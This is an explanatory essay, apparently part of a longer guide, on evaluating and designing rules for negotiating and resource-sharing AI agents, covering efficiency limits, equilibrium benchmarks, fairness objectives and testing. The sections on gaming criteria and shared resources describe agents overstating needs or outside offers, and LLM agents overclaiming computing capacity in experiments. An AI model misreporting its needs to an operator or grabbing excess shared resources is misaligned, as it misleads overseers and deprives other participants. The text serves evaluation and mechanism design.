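Suppose a marketplace asks a buyer and a seller what an item is worth to them, and is designed to complete every sale in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does. If the price rises with the buyer's report, the buyer will understate its value. The marketplace can remove this incentive by charging the buyer the seller's value, which is the lowest report that would still get the buyer the item. For the same reason, it must pay the seller the buyer's value. If a car is worth $14,000 to the buyer and $12,000 to the seller, the buyer pays $12,000, the seller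 receives $14,000, and the marketplace loses $2,000. Entry fees could cover the loss, but a buyer with little chance of gaining from a trade would refuse to pay one. Any other efficient and truthful scheme has the same problem on average.

A standard example shows how much value private information can cost. Suppose the buyer's value *b* and the seller's value *s* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale happened, the average gain would be 1/6. The best scheme that is voluntary, truthful and budget-balanced makes a sale only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. Its average gain is

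∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

where *x* is the difference between the two values and 1 − *x* is its probability density. That is about 84% of 1/6. The scheme misses nearly 44% of the worthwhile sales, but they are the ones that matter least.

Agents can reach the same result by making sealed offers and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers (2/3)*b* + 1/12 and the seller asks for (2/3)*s* + 1/4, where *b* and *s* are their values on a scale from 0 to 1. If values range from $0 to $1,000, a buyer who values the good at $800 offers $617 and a seller who values it at $700 asks for $717. They don't trade and miss a gain of $100, although neither could have expected to do better with a different offer. A fixed price of $500 that each side can only accept or refuse is simpler and gives nobody a reason to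 lie, but it realises only 75% of the possible gains.

An evaluator who expects 100% efficiency will therefore blame agents for losses they couldn't have avoided. If two agents in this example realise 70% of the possible gains, about 16 of the 30 missing percentage points are unattainable under any scheme with the other three properties. Poor bargaining or a poor choice of rules can explain at most the other 14.

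The 84% figure applies only to this example. If the seller's value were always below $400 and the buyer's always above $600, a fixed price of $500 would realise all the gains. Two agents that always told the truth could also realise all the gains, but either principal could then benefit by switching to an agent that lies.

### What evaluators can measure instead

Experimenters can avoid the problem of hidden payoffs by assigning the payoffs themselves. In one task from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other has the reverse values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their payoffs are (200, 200). If they split both goods evenly, their payoffs are (150, 150), which is also equal but only 75% efficient.

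The task had several versions with different values. When two small Llama models negotiated it in ordinary conversation, their deals were 75–76% efficient, about what even splits would achieve in the version above. Requiring formal offers raised the figure to about 83% for the larger model and barely changed it for the smaller one. Measuring equality alone would not have revealed this inefficiency, though each result comes from only 30 trials.

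Even with assigned payoffs, mistakes in reading the results can be larger than the effect being studied. At first, the software that detected agreements recorded a success rate of 70% for the smaller model in ordinary conversation. In a new run with corrected software, the rate was 90%. The researchers then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements in the wrong format, which puts the true rate at about 97%.

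Agents can also reach a good outcome through behaviour that would cause trouble elsewhere. The same researchers ran auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that honest bidding is the best strategy. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, at 90. The larger model won with a bid of exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller one's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and only one was exactly 90. The difference had no effect against these rivals, but a bid of 75 would lose to a rival that honestly bid 80, wasting 10 units of value. A company that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore test the agent again, even if the old model's deals were all efficient.

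Assigned payoffs also let an evaluator calculate an *equilibrium benchmark*, the result that ideal self-interested agents would achieve under the same rules. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, such agents would have kept 96% of the surplus after delay, while the language models kept about two thirds, so most of the models' loss was avoidable. Many games have several equilibria, so the evaluator has to say which one is the benchmark.

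When a contract has too many terms for anyone to calculate the best outcome, an evaluator can measure regret against the best outcome found by a search program or in many repeated negotiations. Suppose the best result in 100 runs of the supply contract is Balanced, with a total of 100. A run that ends in Stalled has a measured regret of 60, but its true regret is at least 70, because Lopsided has a total of 110. This method can underestimate regret but not overestimate it, and agents that always make the same mistake will appear to have no regret.

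Checking for loss-making contracts is easier because each side needs only its own payoffs. A buyer's software can compare expected sales revenue with the total payment before its agent signs. This would have caught the earlier example, in which a buyer pays $2,500 for 60 units but can expect to sell fewer than 40. The check depends on the quality of the sales forecast, but it doesn't rely on the language model to do the arithmetic.

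Such a check should be invisible to the counterparty. If a marketplace openly blocked every offer below the seller's minimum, a buyer's agent could keep lowering its offer until the marketplace blocked one, and so learn the minimum.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested a different kind of automated check, which read each message before the other agent received it. The check blocked messages that broke the rules, such as an offer after the deadline, and flagged any offer that was worse for the sender than its previous one. With the check, efficiency varied less between negotiations. Average efficiency rose from 76% to 78% for the smaller model and fell slightly for the larger one. The check did not test whether a contract would lose money.

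### How agents can game a criterion

Once a criterion affects who gets what, agents have a reason to distort the numbers that go into it. Suppose a buyer and a seller can create 100 together, and a marketplace splits the surplus equally. If both honestly report that they would get nothing without a deal, each receives 50. If the seller falsely claims to have another offer worth 40, the marketplace calculates a surplus of 60 and gives the seller 40 plus half of 60, or 70, which leaves the buyer 30. If each falsely claims to have another offer worth 60, there appears to be no surplus, and the marketplace rejects a deal worth 100.

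The marketplace could ask for proof of the other offer, but some baselines have no records to verify them. For example, a firm may be the only one that knows what waiting another month would cost it.

Overstated needs cause similar problems when agents share a resource. Suppose four agents each need 30 units of computing capacity, but only 100 units are available. If the operator divides capacity in proportion to requests and all four agents are honest, each receives 25. If one asks for 60 instead, it receives 40, which is 10 more than it can use, and the others receive 20 each. If all four ask for 60, each gets 25 again, but the operator has lost its only information about what they need.

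A cap of 30 per agent would prevent this, but it can waste capacity too. If one agent really needs 60 units and the others need 10 each, all four needs fit within 100 units. The cap would still hold the first agent to 30 and leave 40 units idle.

### Rules for a shared resource

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared rules of this kind in 5,280 simulated episodes. Most tested whether rules and automated checks could keep an agent from passing restricted files to another organisation. The other 960 used a shared-capacity game much like the example above. Four agents saw one another's needs and the value of each task, then each made one request for a share of 100 units. The operator scaled the requests down in proportion if they totalled more than 100.

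The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 Mini when the agents were told to maximise the group's total welfare. The highest possible efficiency is 1. The overclaim ratio measures how far requests exceeded needs, and 0 means no overclaiming.

| Rule | Mean efficiency | Mean overclaim ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.64 |
| Cap of 30 that the agents can't see | 0.958 | 0.02 |
| Cap of 30 that the agents can see | 0.903 | 0.07 |
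| Visible cap, plus an instruction to request only what the task needs | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Congestion pricing (charging for use when demand is high) | 0.968 | 0.04 |

All four rules did better than no cap. Congestion pricing was the most efficient, perhaps because it lets an agent with a large and valuable task still get what it needs. Agents stopped overclaiming when instructed to request only what they needed, but the result was less efficient than under congestion pricing, so overclaiming was not the only source of waste.

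With no cap, agents told to serve only their own principals did much better than agents told to serve everyone. The former had an efficiency of 0.997 and never overclaimed. Some of the latter reasoned that the good of the group justified requesting enough for its wider needs, and when several did this at once, they crowded one another out. An agent will not necessarily serve a group well just because its instructions mention the group's welfare.

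These comparisons are exploratory. Abdullah X noticed the effect of the cooperative instruction only after the main analysis, and saw it in one older model across 24 scenarios. The agents also played only one round, so self-interested agents had no chance to learn that overclaiming can benefit them.

The planned part of the experiment tested whether seeing the 30-unit cap changes what agents request, focusing on agents that needed less than that. With total welfare as the goal, 2 of 256 requests were for exactly 30 units when the cap was hidden, compared with 16 of 256 when it was visible. For self-interested agents, the number rose from 0 to 7. Some agents evidently took the cap as a suggested amount. Instructing agents to request only what they needed brought both counts to zero. Adding this instruction seems better than hiding the cap, since principals can reasonably expect to know the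 rules that apply to them.

### Putting fairness into the objective

Developers can also change what the agents, or the system that coordinates them, try to achieve. The simplest objective is a weighted sum,

(1 − *w*) × total payoff + *w* × fairness score,

where *w* is between 0 and 1. Developers can use this sum, or a welfare function such as the Nash product, as the reward in training. Kumar and Yeoh point out some drawbacks. Developers may have to retrain the agents extensively, and learning becomes harder because the target can shift as the agents learn. The approach also assumes that agents will accept lower payoffs for the sake of the group, which is unrealistic if they serve competing principals.

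Their own method therefore does not change how the agents are trained. Each agent first learns to estimate the long-run payoff of every action available to it. A central arbitrator collects these estimates and would normally choose the combination of actions with the highest total. In Kumar and Yeoh's method, the arbitrator first adjusts each estimate for fairness, so an operator can change *w* without retraining.

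One of their experiments shows why the adjustment needs care. Four agents compete for one job over 100 steps, and each handover loses a step of pay. If one agent keeps the job throughout, it earns 100 and the others earn nothing. Frequent turn-taking reduces the total to 50. The best equal arrangement gives each agent 24, for a total of 96, so careful planning achieves equality while reducing total earnings by only 4%.

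Adding a fairness score to each agent's estimate is not enough to produce this arrangement. Suppose fairness is the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, the agent with the job has earned 10, and another agent has earned 1. If the first agent keeps the job and earns 1 more, the score rises by about 0.10. If the other agent earned that 1 instead, the score would rise by about 0.69. But the first agent's estimate reflects only changes in its own payoff, so it shows no fairness gain from giving up the job, and the agent keeps the job even when *w* is 1. Kumar and Yeoh add a correction that compares the two gains and lowers the value of keeping the job. With a moderate correction, their method came close to the best equal arrangement.

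They also tested the method on data from New York, with 1,000 simulated vehicles serving morning ride requests in Manhattan. They raised the fairness weight and plotted how evenly trips were spread among drivers against the share of requests met. Their method offered a better trade-off between the two than an earlier method designed for ridesharing. With one version of the earlier method, a high fairness weight left trips less evenly spread than no fairness adjustment. An operator therefore needs to measure the effect of a fairness weight rather than assume that a higher one is fairer.

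In a third test, the method assigned households to four kinds of help intended to keep them from becoming homeless again. Kumar and Yeoh grouped the households in 38 ways, such as by race or family size. For 90% of these groupings, the method could reduce the Gini index of the groups' risks by 60%. Making the risks more equal can raise the total risk, so they also tracked the percentage increase in the total, called the price of fairness.

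The arbitrator relies on the agents' estimates, which is reasonable when one operator runs them all. If the agents served different principals, each would have a reason to exaggerate its gain from an action.

### Efficiency, comfort and fairness

A total can hide how much inconvenience each participant accepts to produce it. Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, treat this as a separate goal. In their energy example, each household's agent chooses among several daily schedules for using electricity. The grid works best when total demand is steady, but a household may dislike the schedule that would help most. The agents try to minimise

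*w*₁*G* + *w*₂*L* + *w*₃*U*,

where *G* measures how uneven total demand is, *L* is the households' average discomfort and *U* is the standard deviation of their discomfort. The weights add up to 1.

All three terms matter. Without *U*, a few households might bear most of the discomfort. Without *L*, the agents could achieve perfect fairness by making everyone equally uncomfortable. If only *L* counts, each household gets its favourite schedule, regardless of the effect on the grid.

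No central arbitrator is needed to measure unfairness. If *k* is the sum of the *N* households' discomfort scores and *K* is the sum of their squares, then

*U* = √(*K*/*N* − (*k*/*N*)²).

For two households with scores of 1 and 3, *k* is 4, *K* is 10 and *U* is 1. The agents form a tree and pass these running totals along it in messages they already send. The totals depend on the discomfort each household reports, so a household could exaggerate to get a better schedule.

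Nikolić and colleagues tried all 5,151 combinations of weights in steps of 0.01 on three datasets: one artificial, one based on real electricity use and one based on real bike sharing. The agents settled on a plan within 35 rounds of adjustment. When efficiency and fairness had equal weight, unfairness fell sharply in the electricity data but stayed roughly constant in the other two datasets. In the bike-sharing data, discomfort was fairly even from the start, so there was little to improve.

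The inefficiency scores were much larger numbers than the scores for the other two measures, so they dominated the result until their weight was close to zero. Giving fairness a weight of 0.5 therefore did not make it half of the decision. An operator who wants the weights to reflect each measure's influence must first put the three measures on comparable scales.

In the bike-sharing data, only 17 of the solutions were on the Pareto frontier. An exact minimum of an objective with three positive weights is always Pareto-efficient, so the agents must usually have failed to reach one. Most solutions were close together, which suggests that the agents usually came close. Including efficiency in an objective doesn't guarantee an efficient result, so someone still needs to check the result.

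### Searching for unfair behaviour

Training for fairness improves behaviour only in situations like those the agents meet in training. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, therefore propose searching for situations in which trained agents produce unfair results. They measure fairness with *Jain's index*,

*J* = (Σ*xᵢ*)²/(*N* × Σ*xᵢ*²),

where *xᵢ* is agent *i*'s total reward and *N* is the number of agents. For rewards of zero or more, *J* is 1 if all agents receive the same amount and 1/*N* if one agent receives everything. For the buyer and seller in the supply contract, Balanced scores 1 and Lopsided scores 0.65.

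The search begins with thousands of random runs. A model trained on earlier runs predicts which ones are likely to be unfair, and the program keeps those, along with runs in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions. It then creates variations, for example by changing the agents' positions halfway through a run and letting them continue. Variations that look promising become the starting point for the next round. The program counts a failure only if the index from an actual run is at or below a set threshold.

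Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents in simple games. The agents were small programs trained by trial and error, not language models. In one game, three predators chase one prey, and a typical failure leaves one predator far behind the other two. The table shows the average number of failures found for agents that learned independently.

| Game | Threshold | Random testing | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
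| Covering landmarks | 0.80 | 84 | 1,127 |
| Collecting food | 0.67 | 4,702 | 20,592 |
| Chasing prey | 0.80 | 883 | 4,523 |

FairTest also found more failures than three other search methods, none of which beat random testing in the chasing game. But its advantage may come partly from how Wang and Xie counted failures. They gave every method a budget of 18,000 runs but report more than 20,000 failures for FairTest in the food game, so they must have included runs outside the budget or counted some runs more than once.

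A targeted search also can't show how common failures are, because it looks for bad cases. Random testing is better for estimating the failure rate. If the random testing used the full 18,000 runs, about 0.5% of ordinary runs failed in the landmark game, 5% in the chasing game and 26% in the food game. A developer could use random tests to estimate this rate and a targeted search to find cases worth fixing.

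Like the Gini index, Jain's index ignores the size of the rewards, as Wang and Xie acknowledge. Two firms that each lost 50 would score the same as two that each gained 50. A search that uses only this index would never report Stalled as a failure.

A system can also score well on fairness because it performs its main task badly. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents decided on artificial credit applications. In one version, four agents running on a small Llama model each gave an opinion, and a fifth made the decision. The group approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. The gaps between demographic groups shrank only because almost everyone was approved. With a much larger Llama model, approvals ranged from 75% for applicants with poor credit to 90% for those with good credit.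 Evaluators should therefore report a fairness score together with a measure of how well the system performs its main task.

### Reward, constraint or monitored quantity

A developer can reward agents for meeting a criterion, an operator can block any deal that violates it, or either can monitor it and intervene when the results are poor. Rewards let agents make up for doing badly in one respect by doing well in another, which a hard constraint like blocking deals doesn't allow. Monitoring doesn't restrict individual deals, but it can reveal patterns across many of them. The table shows which method may suit each criterion best.

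| Criterion | As a reward | As a hard constraint | As a monitored quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | Weak, because it leaves most pairs of outcomes unranked | Impractical, because someone must know every feasible deal | **Good in simulations with assigned payoffs** |
| Individual rationality | Risky, because a large gain can outweigh a loss | **Good, because each side can check its own payoff** | Useful for finding agents that often sign bad contracts |
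| Total surplus | **Good if constraints rule out harmful deals** | Poor, because no single minimum suits every deal | Good in simulations, compared with an equilibrium benchmark |
| Fairness | Useful with a small weight | Risky, because it can block deals that help both sides | **Good across many deals** |
| Harm to outsiders | Useful if the harm is easy to measure | **Good for known harms such as price-fixing** | Necessary for harms that are small or widely spread |

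The supply contract shows why losses call for a constraint rather than a penalty. Suppose a developer trains agents on all three parties' total surplus, minus a penalty of 0.5 for every unit that anyone loses. Losing still comes first, with a score of 115 against 110 for Lopsided. Lopsided comes first only if the penalty is more than 1 per unit, and a loss-making contract with a larger total would need a larger penalty. A rule against signing loss-making contracts excludes Losing whatever the total is.

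With Losing and Collusive excluded, Lopsided has a higher total surplus than Balanced, at 110 to 100. Subtracting a small multiple *β* of the gap between the buyer's and seller's gains can reverse this ranking. Lopsided then scores 110 − 80*β* and Balanced still scores 100, so Balanced ranks higher if *β* is above 1/8. A value of 0.2 achieves this without causing levelling down.

This combination works well when one developer trains both agents in a simulation. It is harder to sustain in an open market, where most buyers would probably choose an agent that will get them Lopsided over one trained to prefer Balanced. Fairness between rival principals therefore depends more on the marketplace, which can set the same rules for every agent and monitor the results.

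A measure becomes less useful for monitoring when developers use it as a reward, because the agents have learned to score well on it. If training rewards a high Jain's index, for example, evaluators should also look at the lowest and total payoffs.

The operator of a live marketplace usually can't see payoffs, but besides comparing prices, it can track how often each model's users cancel or dispute contracts and how many negotiations end without a deal. These are only rough signs of unfairness or waste, but agents can't distort them just by misreporting their costs or needs to the operator.
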